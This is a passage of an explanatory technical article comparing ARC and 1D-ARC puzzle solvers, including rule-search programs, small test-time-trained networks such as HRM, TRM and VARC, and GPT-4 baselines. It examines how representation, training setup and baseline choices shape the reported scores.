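| Hollow | HOLLOW | 100% |
| Denoise, one or several colours | IDENTITY for the objects to keep | 100%, 98% |
| Pattern Copy, one or several colours | RESHAPE | 100% each |
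| Recolour by Size | RECOLOUR | 100% |
| Recolour by Odd Even | RECOLOUR | 96% |
| Recolour by Size Comparison | RECOLOUR | 32% |
| Mirror | none | 28% |
| Flip | none | 12% |

Flip is the only type on which GPT-4 did better than the solver. The Mirror and Flip tasks suggest that the missing reflection operation is not the solver's only problem. Reflecting a single-colour block across a point only changes its position, because the block itself looks the same afterwards. The solver can match any one demonstration pair by moving the block, and it matched all the demonstration pairs in 90% of the Mirror tasks. But the distance the block must move depends on how far it is from the point, and the solver has no good way of working out this relationship because it considers each object separately. This probably explains why it got only 28% of the test inputs right. Flipping a single-colour block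 in place changes nothing, so the Flip tasks presumably involve blocks of more than one colour, which the solver can't treat as single objects.

Recolour by Size Comparison shows that having the right operation isn't always enough, because the solver can change colours but can't compare objects with one another. The same weakness affects the ARC task in which the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue. Joffe and Eliasmith show that the solver learns prototypes of a short stripe and a tall one, which work as long as the shortest and tallest stripes in the test input are about the same heights as those in the demonstration pairs. A person would learn to look for the shortest and tallest stripes, whatever their heights.

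On Padded Fill, the solver found rules that reproduced the demonstration pairs in every task, but it answered fewer than half of the test inputs correctly, so its rules were often wrong or at least incomplete.

### The same test in other languages

If scores on 1D-ARC depend mainly on whether a solver has the right operations, a different solver with better-matched operations should do well on it even if it does badly on ARC. Hocquette and Cropper provide a good test of this. They ran ARGA on both sets, along with a general-purpose program that had no operations for images at all:

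| Solver, with up to one hour per task | 1D-ARC | ARC-AGI-1 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ARGA | 94% | 12% |
| Popper, with cells as separate facts | 69% | 22% |

ARGA's transformations include moving by one cell, moving until contact, filling, hollowing, mirroring and flipping, so they cover many of the 1D-ARC types. This overlap is not very surprising, since all three of ARGA's developers later helped make 1D-ARC. On ARC itself the order is reversed. One reason is that ARGA assumes the output grid is the same size as the input grid. This rules out 138 of ARC's 400 training tasks, an effect that 1D-ARC scores could not have measured.

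Popper is an existing program that learns logical rules from examples. Hocquette and Cropper gave it each cell as a separate fact, such as "the cell in row 2, column 5 is blue", along with basic arithmetic and a few simple relations, such as the height of the grid and its middle row. Popper looked for rules that predict the colour of each output cell. One ARC task requires drawing green lines between blue cells. Popper was not given the concept of a line, but it found three rules: blue cells stay blue, a cell between two blue cells in the same row turns green, and so does a cell between two blue cells in the same column.

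Breaking a task up in this way keeps the search small, because Popper can find each rule separately and then combine them instead of finding one long sequence that produces the whole grid. When Hocquette and Cropper gave Popper more conventional languages, which process whole lists step by step, it solved none of the tasks in either set. The search program was the same, so nearly all of its success came from how the researchers described the grids. The better description still has obvious gaps. For example, Popper struggled with a task that asks for the most common colour, because it had no operation for counting.

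These results are strong evidence that a high score on 1D-ARC mainly reflects how well a solver's language covers the test. Choosing the right operation and finding its settings from three examples still takes some reasoning. But a person who lacks a ready-made idea can often build one from simpler ideas. Popper did this with lines, in a limited way. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver mostly can't, because it can't chain its operations.

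### The case for built-in structure

Joffe and Eliasmith have reasonable arguments for building so much into a solver. Their encoding includes useful assumptions, such as that nearby positions are alike, which let single-layer networks learn useful conditions from so little data. The same family of encodings underlies Spaun, a large computer model of the brain, so the researchers expect the general approach to work on other problems, even though this solver is only for ARC.

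They also argue that the solver is efficient, since it uses neither brute force nor large neural networks and examines only a few candidate solutions closely. Ferré's results with MADIL, another rule-search program, also suggest that a well-guided search needs to consider few candidates. MADIL breaks the input and output grids into parts and favours the shortest description, on the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that compresses it most. It found a program that fitted the demonstration pairs in 69 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, after considering an average of only 45 candidates in each. It found 80% of these programs within 20 seconds on a single processor. The programs that also solved the test had an average of 15 elements and a maximum of 46. Many of these elements are smaller than a typical ARC operation, but a brute-force search could not have reached programs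 of that length.

The third advantage is that people can read the result. A solution from Joffe and Eliasmith's solver is a short list of rules, and even the learned conditions are fairly easy to inspect, because the researchers can turn a prototype back into a picture. In the task with the stripes, the picture shows which heights the network detects, so people can see that the solver has learned "short" and "tall" instead of "shortest" and "tallest".

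None of this has yet made up for the gaps in the languages. MADIL scored 7% on the private set in the 2024 competition, about a third of Icecuber's 2020 score, even though Icecuber's search was much less selective. Ferré lists many features MADIL still lacks, including spirals, overlapping objects and relations such as "on top of", but doubts that adding more operations would be enough to solve ARC. Joffe and Eliasmith likewise acknowledge that their solver recombines existing ideas and doesn't address where those ideas come from. They write that a truly general system would have to be "DSL-open", able to discover new operations while it works on a task.

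## Small neural networks trained on the test puzzles' own examples

A neural network does not need a hand-written list of operations. It turns an input grid into an output grid through a long series of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct grid and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights may represent a rule that no programmer wrote.

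Since 2025, several researchers have successfully trained small networks on only a few demonstration pairs, which is normally far too little data. These networks have between 76,000 and 27 million weights and were not trained on any text. DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025, has 671 billion weights. The small networks solved between 20% and 55% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 3% for Joffe and Eliasmith's solver.

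### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

The best known of these networks is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation tasks, compared with leaderboard scores of 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They attributed the result to HRM's brain-inspired design.

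HRM starts with random weights. Its training material consists of the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from ConceptARC, and the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks on which the researchers then test it. They make about 1,000 variants of every task by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring its grids. In the task shown earlier in which coloured cells fall to the bottom, for example, a quarter-turn clockwise makes the cells move to the left edge instead:

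```
Test input       Rotated and recoloured

0 0 4            0 3 0 0
0 0 0            0 0 0 0
1 0 0            2 0 0 7
0 0 5
```

Each variant has its own label, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. The label is essential because HRM has to produce the output from one input grid and one label, without the task's other pairs. Whatever it has learned about the rule for that variant must therefore be in the label and the weights.

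The network has a fast part that updates twice for every update of its slow part, a design Wang and colleagues compare to brain areas that work at different speeds. After two such cycles, the network produces a draft of the output grid. During training, the program compares the draft with the correct grid, adjusts the weights, and lets the network continue from its current internal state to make a better draft. This can repeat for up to 16 rounds, and the network also learns to predict when to stop.

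To answer a test input, HRM solves 1,000 variants of it, and the program then reverses the changes to each answer. For the variant above, this would look as follows:

```
HRM's answer     Changes reversed

3 0 0 0          0 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0
2 7 0 0          0 0 4
                 1 0 5
```

The different variants often lead to different final grids. The program counts how often each grid appears and submits the two most common ones.

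### Why the rules allow this

ARC provides demonstration pairs for the solver to learn from, so training on them isn't cheating, as training on the test would be in most of machine learning. HRM never trains on the test outputs of the evaluation tasks, so it can't simply memorise the answers.

Test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the demonstration pairs of the tasks it is about to solve, was already common on ARC before HRM. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit it with the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The winning teams applied it to networks that had already had a lot of other training, whereas HRM starts untrained.

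Test-time training still differs from prompting a language model in ways that affect a comparison. A prompted model receives the demonstration pairs as text and its weights don't change, so it can attempt an unplanned task immediately. HRM must first train on a new task, because the task has no label until then. HRM also trains on the pairs of all 400 evaluation tasks together, so what it learns from one test task can help with another, whereas a language model's prompt normally contains only one task.

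### What ARC Prize found when it took HRM apart

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, describes experiments led by Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI company Ndea. The team roughly reproduced the original result, which it gives as 41%, then changed parts of the system to see what the score depended on.

They replaced the fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer, the standard kind of network behind language models, with the same number of weights. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. When neither network refined its drafts, they scored the same. HRM does more computing than a transformer of the same size, which may account for some of the gap. The division into fast and slow parts therefore can't explain most of HRM's score on ARC.

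Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a transformer and found HRM about twice as good. But by their description, HRM differed from that transformer in both its hierarchical design and its flexible number of refinement rounds, so the comparison couldn't show which of the two helped.

ARC Prize's results suggest that refinement explains much of HRM's performance on ARC. Letting the network refine its draft once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points more than a network trained with only one. HRM's performance on ARC is therefore unlikely to come mainly from extra rounds on each test input. Wang and colleagues had already observed that extra rounds at test time helped a lot with Sudoku but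 hardly at all with ARC.

The refinement result doesn't refute the whole brain-inspired account, because feedback loops were one of the features Wang and colleagues took from the brain. But the Universal Transformer, an older design, already had a similar loop and a similar method for determining when to stop it.

Next, the team removed the 400 training tasks and the ConceptARC tasks, leaving only the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of the full version's 41%. This rules out the idea that HRM mainly learns a general reasoning skill from one set of tasks and applies it to another. ARC Prize compares the process to searching for a program, except that training stores the program in the network's weights instead of writing it as code.

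The last group of experiments varied the number of augmented variants per task. HRM did nearly as well with 300 as with 1,000, and even 30 brought it within 4% of its best performance. The variants mattered more for training than for voting on the final answer. A good score therefore requires training on many altered copies of each task, but not a vote among 1,000 answers. The original claim, by contrast, suggested brain-like learning from very few examples.

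Wang and colleagues also argued more directly that HRM resembles the brain. They found that activity was about three times as varied in the slow part of the network as in the fast part. In the mouse cortex, the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation. The measurements also came from a network trained on Sudoku, so they are weak evidence about why HRM can solve ARC tasks.

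None of these experiments invalidates HRM's score. It fell to 32% on hidden tasks, but ARC Prize considered this impressive for such a small network and wrote that a system fitted only to the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or less. The experiments also covered only ARC, so they don't show whether the fast and slow parts help with the hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes on which HRM also did well.

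### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, argued that the biological reasoning behind HRM made it hard to tell which parts of the model were useful. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps HRM's refinement but drops most of the rest, and it replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights. TRM solved 44.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks and 7.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM.

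TRM keeps a current answer and a working state that serves as a kind of scratchpad. The network updates the working state six times, using the input grid, the current answer and the previous state. It then uses the new state to update the answer. It does all of this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. HRM's slow and fast parts in effect stored the answer and the scratchpad, so Jolicoeur-Martineau saw no need to explain them as levels of a hierarchy.

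Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed the training. HRM adjusts its weights using only the last two of the six steps in each round. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem that applies when a network's internal state has settled, but she pointed out that HRM's state probably hasn't settled by then. TRM instead uses all seven steps of its last pass. On hard Sudoku puzzles, this change alone raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

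Most of her detailed tests used Sudoku, and the results don't necessarily carry over to ARC. Removing attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate distant parts of its input, raised TRM's score on Sudoku from 74.7% to 87.4% but lowered its score on ARC-AGI-1 from 44.6% to 29.6%. It is therefore hard to say which of her simplifications produced the gain of about four points on ARC.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released. It solved 40% of the public evaluation tasks with the usual vote among 1,000 variants, but 29.25% with a single attempt at the unaltered test input. With the vote, it reached 38.25% after the first of its four recursion steps, and further steps raised this only to about 40.5%. As with HRM, repetition may be important for training the network, but it adds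 little once the network is trained.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also replaced TRM's correct labels with random or blank ones, and it solved none of the 400 tasks. This is expected from the design, since TRM, like HRM, sees no demonstration pairs when it answers and so needs the right label to identify which rule to apply. They suggest that the label may work as a key to a stored program, which the small network then runs. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't examine the inside of the network.

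### A transformer without recursion

The developer mvakde has since matched TRM's score without recursion. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small eight-layer transformer, released in March 2026, that trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one high-end gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Like HRM and TRM, it trains on the demonstration pairs of all the evaluation tasks together.

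Two features of the network made a particularly large difference. One was a label for each task, without which the score fell to 24%. This is consistent with the 0% for TRM, because Roye-Azar and colleagues changed the labels of a trained network that had learned to depend on them, whereas mvakde seems to have trained a new network without any. The other feature was encoding each cell's position with three coordinates. The score also fell to 24% when the network instead received a single number for the cell's place in a long line. GPT-4's trouble with vertical bars, described earlier, had a similar cause.

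mvakde concludes that researchers were too quick to credit recursion for the success of HRM and TRM. The result does show that a network can reach 44% without it. It doesn't show that recursion was useless in TRM, because the two systems also differ in their training data, number of layers and position encoding.

### One network for each puzzle

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University took learning from very little data much further in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). Their model, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights. It starts each puzzle with new random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and solved 20% of the evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the training tasks.

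CompressARC works by compression. Ferré's MADIL, described in the previous section, also looks for the shortest description of a task, but searches for it among explicit programs. CompressARC uses a network that tries to reproduce the whole puzzle, including the test pair, from a compact code made of random-looking numbers. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

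The KL term measures how much information the code contains by comparing the code's distribution, N(μ, Σ), with pure noise, N(0, I). It is zero if the code is pure noise. The cross-entropy term measures how much extra information a program would need to correct the network's mistakes in the known grids. The sum is roughly the length of a compressed description of the puzzle. It doesn't include the missing test output, so the network can fill in that grid in any way without penalty. Liao and Gu expect that a network that gives a short description of the known grids will usually fill in the missing one correctly.

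In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver must colour each box according to its position, such as red at the top, magenta in the middle and blue at the bottom. After 50 training steps, the network drew the blue lines in the right places but had not learned how to place the other colours. After 200 steps, it filled areas between the lines with blobs of colour. By step 350, most boxes had the right colour, and by step 1,500 the network produced the whole answer with only occasional mistakes. When Liao and Gu examined the code, they found that it stored the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person might describe the rule.

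Although CompressARC uses no training data, its designers built a lot of knowledge into it. Rotating or flipping a puzzle, swapping its colours or reordering its pairs doesn't change how the network treats it. The network also has special operations for shifting things by one cell and carrying information along a row or column. Liao and Gu used the public training tasks to help choose these features. They also trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on one puzzle at a time, and it solved only 0.75% of the evaluation tasks. Most of CompressARC's success therefore seems to depend on its specialised design and training method, much as a rule-search program's success depends on its operations.

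### Puzzles as images

Vision ARC (VARC), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the highest score in this group. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treat each grid as a picture and use a vision transformer, a common type of network for recognising images. They place the grid at a random position on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells and enlarge it by a random amount. This teaches the network that an object stays the same when it moves or changes size. Random enlargement alone added 6.2 points to the score.

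VARC first trains on the 400 public training tasks. For each evaluation task, it then trains for about 70 seconds on augmented copies of that task's demonstration pairs, answers, and returns to its earlier weights before the next task. With 18 million weights, it solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Combining two networks, with 73 million weights in total and several training runs for each, raised the scores to 60.4% and 11.1%.

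Much of this result comes from voting. A single attempt solved 35.9% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while the most common answer among 510 differently placed and altered copies of the test input solved 49.8%. Allowing a second answer, as the benchmark permits, raised the total to 54.5%.

The table shows the main results on the public evaluation tasks. CompressARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 comes from Chollet and colleagues.

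| System | Training on other tasks | Evaluation tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | ARC and ConceptARC | trained together | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | ARC and ConceptARC | trained together | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| mvakde's transformer | ARC and ConceptARC | trained together | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | none | trained separately | 20% | 4% |
| VARC | ARC, plus generated examples | trained separately | 54.5% | 8.3% |

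### How much the other tasks help

HRM still scored 31% when trained only on the evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize concluded that learning from other tasks had limited value. But HRM trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together, so what it learned from one could help it solve another. ARC Prize hadn't had time to train HRM on each task separately, and guessed that its score would then drop to about the level of CompressARC.

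Later experiments on similar networks fit this guess. When mvakde trained the transformer on each task separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) trained TRM the same way, and it solved at most 19.6% of the tasks. Training it first on the public training tasks raised its best score to 37.5%. About half of TRM's best score therefore comes from training on other tasks, considerably more than the drop from 41% to 31% suggested for HRM.

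VARC depends less on earlier training on other tasks. In the same study, its best score was 35.5% without any earlier training and 40.0% with it. Its built-in assumptions about images may make up for some of the missing training. However, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck warn against ranking the two systems, partly because VARC has more than twice as many weights. They also ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

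Training on all the test tasks together doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues found that VARC scored about 10 points higher when it trained on each evaluation task separately, perhaps because joint training made it forget what it had learned earlier. They also point out that a solver can't generally expect to receive many unfamiliar tasks at once. mvakde accepts this criticism as valid but not decisive.

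### What "small" leaves out

A network's size, such as "7 million weights", doesn't show how much computing goes into an answer. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measured the effect of that computing on VARC and TRM by varying how many times they presented each training pair. Without earlier training, and with about 15,000 presentations per task, VARC solved 26.1% of the tasks, almost exactly what Hu and colleagues had found in a similar experiment. With about 300,000 presentations and more variants, it solved 35.5%. For TRM, the larger amount of training raised the best score from 2.4% to 19.6%.

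The extra training increased the time per task from 1–3 minutes to 22–30 minutes on an A100, a powerful graphics processor for AI. Jolicoeur-Martineau's original TRM took about three days on four newer processors, or about 43 minutes of processor time for each of the 400 evaluation tasks. Most of the computation goes into learning a task, and the networks are fast after that.

Language models also vary widely in how much computing they use. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated 96 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, while the Deep Think version generated 138,000. Training a language model also takes far more computing than any of the systems in this section, although that training serves millions of other uses. mvakde argues that it is unfair to count all of a small network's training but leave out a language model's. That seems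 right if the question is how much computing it takes to create a solver from scratch. For someone who already has access to a language model, the computing needed for the next task matters more.

The amount of training data also depends on what one counts. Wang and colleagues describe HRM as learning from about 1,000 examples, but with 1,000 variants of each of 960 tasks, it has nearly a million versions of tasks to learn from. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck calculate the total number of training examples a network sees as

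B = D × V × P

where D is the number of original demonstration pairs, V is the number of variants and P is how often the network sees each one. For TRM's training on the public training tasks, this is 1,302 × 1,001 × 100, or about 130 million. A rotated copy contains no new rule, so these are worth much less than 130 million original examples. But they do teach the network that colours and directions are interchangeable, which it would otherwise have to work out from very few pairs.

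For VARC, Hu and colleagues also added 1,000 examples per training task from the RE-ARC generators. These examples show the same rules applied to new grids, which rotating and recolouring can't do. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left them out, VARC's best score was 40.0%, compared with the published 54.5%. The two studies also used different training settings, but the generated examples probably account for much of the gap.

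The usual parameter counts for HRM and TRM leave out the table of labels. mvakde calls TRM's figure of 7 million misleading because training also adjusts more than 100 million parameters in that table. The table may be several times larger than that. With 960 tasks, about 1,000 variants of each and 512 parameters per label, it could contain up to 490 million parameters, 70 times as many as the network itself. CompressARC has no such table, but it needs a new set of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, or about 30 million for the 400 evaluation tasks.

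There is a reasonable case for not counting the labels as weights. TRM uses only one label at a time, and each applies to a single variant of a single task, so the table is more like a collection of notes on particular puzzles than a general ability to solve them. A language model also produces many temporary numbers as it reads a prompt, and nobody counts those as weights. But it produces them in a single reading of a task it may never have seen, while TRM learns its labels through days of training and can't reuse them for any other puzzle.

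## Whether the language model was given a fair test

A small solver's lead depends as much on the language model's score as on its own. Researchers have good reason to spend more time on their own system than on the baseline they compare it with, and they often copy the baseline's score from an older paper. Neither habit is dishonest, but both can make the lead look larger than it is.

### What to look up

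A paper should first give the language model's exact name and date, because a name like "GPT-4" or "Claude" can cover several versions of very different ability. It also matters whether the researchers ran the model themselves, because a score copied from earlier work reflects the model, prompt and settings used then. The paper should also show how the prompt presented the grids, and state whether the model could reason at length, run code or submit several answers, and how much computing it could use.

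*Grid-Bench* (2026) documents all this well, so readers can see each choice even if they disagree with it. The model receives a starting grid and a list of changes, and has to write out the final grid. The paper includes the full prompt and lists the exact version of each of the six models, the service that ran it, the reasoning effort, the limit of 128,000 tokens per answer, and the fact that no tools were allowed. It also notes that one model has no effort setting.

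The amount of computing alone can change a model's score considerably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in its lower-compute configuration and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. A paper that compares its solver with "o3" could use either number.

### Where the GPT-4 figures come from

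Joffe and Eliasmith report that their solver beat GPT-4 on 17 of the 18 types of task in 1D-ARC. The exception is Flip, where GPT-4 scored 70% and the solver 12%. They give no overall score for GPT-4, but its scores on each type average 41.6%, or 374 of the 900 tasks. The solver got 748 tasks right (83.1%), exactly twice as many.

The two researchers took their GPT-4 figures from Xu and colleagues, who made 1D-ARC, rather than running the model themselves. Above their table, they give this source and note that the scores come from prompting GPT-4 directly. In the abstract, they say only that the solver outperformed GPT-4.

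Copying the scores had some advantages. Both systems faced the same test, and Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 before the solver existed, so they could not have weakened GPT-4 to make the solver look better. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than two years before Joffe and Eliasmith's paper, and had long stopped being a leading model by then. Yang and colleagues have since tested newer models on 1D-ARC, and a later section covers their results. The settings were also simple. GPT-4 received each task as text, couldn't run code, and ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word at each step instead of varying its answers.

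Joffe and Eliasmith also write that their solver needed "a tiny fraction of the computational cost". This is very plausible for a program with no large neural network, but they give no running times or costs for either system.

They copied their other language-model baselines too. On ConceptARC, they describe the solver's 20.5% as comparable to GPT-4. That figure includes the 16 extra-simple tasks, on which the solver got 52.1% of the test inputs right and for which they list no GPT-4 score. On the other 160 tasks, GPT-4 is slightly ahead, averaging 19.2% to the solver's 17.3%, though "comparable" is still a reasonable description. On KidsARC, the baseline is an average over several language models, so the solver's lead doesn't show that it beat the best of them.

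### Digits, words and separators

Xu and colleagues put some effort into finding a good prompt. They tried several ways of writing a grid as text, and later gave GPT-4 a list of objects instead. This is roughly how one row looks in each format, with the object list simplified and positions counted from 0:

```
Digits                   0333000
Digits with separators   0|3|3|3|0|0|0
Colour words             black|green|green|green|black|black|black
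Object list              colour: green, size: 3, cells: 1, 2, 3
```

They tested each text format on their fifty easy ARC tasks with two kinds of prompt. One contained only instructions and the task, and the other also included two different ARC-like puzzles with step-by-step solutions, to encourage GPT-4 to reason in steps. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4 solved.

| Format | Basic prompt | With two worked examples |
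|---|---|---|
| Digits, no separators | 5 | 9 |
| Digits, vertical bars between them | 11 | 12 |
| Colour words, commas between them | 12 | 13 |
| Colour words, vertical bars between them | 8 | 13 |

With the basic prompt, putting bars between the digits more than doubled the score. One likely reason is that a language model reads text in chunks, and without separators several cells can end up in one chunk. With only fifty tasks, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. But testing only the first format would have given GPT-4 a score of 10% on these tasks, when it could solve 26%.

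For 1D-ARC, Xu and colleagues used the set-up that had worked best of the eight they tried on two-dimensional grids: colour words with bars, plus worked examples. GPT-4 scored 41.6% with it. By the standards of 2023, this was a serious attempt at plain prompting. Showing GPT-4 pictures wouldn't have helped either, since the version that accepts images solved only two of the fifty tasks when the group pasted images of them into ChatGPT.

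Researchers still test text formats. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver built on several leading language models. Its developers compared nine formats, including coordinates, XML tags and Python lists, and chose comma-separated values. They also kept the instructions short because they found that this led the models to suggest a wider range of rules.

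### GPT-4 with a list of objects

GPT-4 could not handle vertical bars and stripes as text, but it had little trouble with them once the rule-search program ARGA had listed the objects. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with object lists on 1D-ARC, where objects were never split across lines, and the improvement was still very large. On Move 3, GPT-4 went from 12 correct answers out of 50 to 49.

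Their main text gives both sets of scores for only five of the 18 types. On those five, GPT-4 rose from 40% to 90%, which is still behind the solver's 98%. The full results are in an appendix and look less favourable to the solver:

| Task type | GPT-4, plain text | GPT-4, object list | Joffe and Eliasmith's solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Move 2 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Move 3 | 24% | 98% | 100% |
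| Move Dynamic | 22% | 74% | 90% |
| Move 2 Towards | 34% | 100% | 98% |
| Fill | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Padded Fill | 26% | 88% | 46% |
| Hollow | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| Flip | 70% | 100% | 12% |
| Mirror | 20% | 26% | 28% |
| Denoise | 36% | 96% | 100% |
| Denoise Multicolour | 60% | 100% | 98% |
| Pattern Copy | 36% | 90% | 100% |
| Pattern Copy Multicolour | 38% | 94% | 100% |
| Recolour by Odd Even | 32% | 26% | 96% |
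| Recolour by Size | 28% | 80% | 100% |
| Recolour by Size Comparison | 20% | 56% | 32% |
| Scaling | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| **All 900 tasks** | **41.6%** | **84.1%** | **83.1%** |

With the object list, GPT-4 solved 757 tasks, nine more than the solver, which is effectively a tie. The appendix table has GPT-4's scores with and without the list, so Joffe and Eliasmith took their baseline from the same table that contains the 84.1%.

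The two systems reach similar totals in different ways. The solver is ahead on 11 types, GPT-4 on five, and they tie on two. Many of the solver's leads are small, while most of GPT-4's advantage comes from Flip and Padded Fill. The solver's biggest lead is on Recolour by Odd Even, where the list didn't help GPT-4 at all and it still had to infer the odd-even rule. Mirror was hard for both systems.

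These results change what can be concluded from the original comparison. If GPT-4 had failed mainly because it couldn't work out the rules, a list of objects would not have doubled its score. Most of the gap between 41.6% and 83.1% must come from a step before or after working out the rule, such as finding the blocks in a row of words or writing out the answer correctly. The list helps with both. Because Xu and colleagues accepted an answer in the same form as the input, GPT-4 can move a block by two cells by changing "cells 1, 2, 3" to "cells 3, 4, 5", without having to repeat the word "black" the right number of times. The list may also have reduced the counting GPT-4 had to do, since its explanations often refer to an object's size.

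The same help had a similar effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, which solved 16% of 1D-ARC from plain text and 52% with the list. GPT-3.5 with the list did better than GPT-4 without it, so on this test the set-up mattered more than the choice between the two models.

The list helped less on harder tasks. With it, GPT-4 solved 23 of the fifty easy ARC tasks instead of 13, 45 of the 149 Mini-ARC tasks instead of 35, and 97 of the 400 ARC training tasks instead of 81. GPT-4's score on the fifty easy tasks fell from 23 to 16 when Xu and colleagues added more information to their best list, namely the links between neighbouring objects.

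### Whether GPT-4 with a tool still counts as GPT-4

Critics could reply that a language model with an object finder is a hybrid system, and that beating GPT-4 should mean beating GPT-4 alone. Xu and colleagues partly agree, writing that readers should think of "ARGA+LLM" as the system doing the task.

The tool also made the tasks easier for GPT-4, because its descriptions highlighted the important parts of each puzzle. ARGA has several hand-designed ways to divide a grid into objects, and the group used whichever one ARGA selected as best for solving each task. This help was especially strong on the fifty ARC tasks, because ARGA had already solved all of them.

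ARGA scored 94% on 1D-ARC when Hocquette and Cropper ran the whole program, including its search for a rule. That is about ten points more than the 84.1% GPT-4 scored with ARGA's object list. GPT-4's result is therefore no argument for using it as a 1D-ARC solver, but it does show what GPT-4 had been missing without the list.

Joffe and Eliasmith's program also starts from ready-made definitions of an object, which weakens the objection. The program does have to choose among those definitions itself, whereas ARGA made that choice for GPT-4. Even so, GPT-4 and the program both had hand-written code for finding objects in the comparison of 84.1% with 83.1%, but only the program had it in the comparison of 41.6% with 83.1%.

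### GPT-4 writing its own programs

A language model can also get past the difficulty by writing code, without an outside object finder. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 108 tasks from 1D-ARC, six of each type. For every task, GPT-4 suggested 16 possible rules in English and wrote four Python programs for each rule. The researchers ran all 64 programs on the demonstration pairs and used the one that fitted the most pairs to answer the test input.

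This method solved 73.1% of the tasks, compared with 39.6% for Xu and colleagues' plain prompting on the same sample. When GPT-4 skipped the English rules and wrote 80 programs directly, it solved 61.1%. Only the method's prompt was specific to grids, and Python has no built-in operation for moving or filling objects in a puzzle.

The solver's 83.1% is still about ten points higher, although a sample of 108 tasks leaves a large margin of error. This is probably the best evidence in the solver's favour. The solver did somewhat better than GPT-4 even when GPT-4 could write code, check it and choose from dozens of attempts, and it almost certainly used far less computing. The Stanford group estimated that turning a single rule into tested programs could cost up to $1.50 on ARC, so checking 64 rules for one task could have cost up to $96.

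The group also tested 100 of the ARC training tasks. Plain prompting solved 17%, programs alone 23%, and programs based on English rules 30%. When GPT-4 stated a rule in English and then drew the grid without a program, it solved only 19%. Much of the benefit therefore came from running and checking code, as it later did in Greenblatt's work with GPT-4o. Icecuber, the 2020 competition winner, solved 43% of the same 100 tasks, so a specialised solver still had a clear lead at the time.

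Joffe and Eliasmith cite this paper in their survey of other solvers but compare their own results only with plain prompting. The same 2023 model has at least three defensible scores on 1D-ARC: about 42% from plain text, 73% when it can run programs, and 84% when given a list of objects. The solver's lead could be 41 points, 10 points or nothing, depending on which score is used.

### The same problem with the models of 2026

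Newer models read grids much better than GPT-4 did, but the harness (the software around the model) can still determine the result. The clearest examples come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. A model may need hundreds of moves to finish a game, so its score can depend on what the harness lets it remember.

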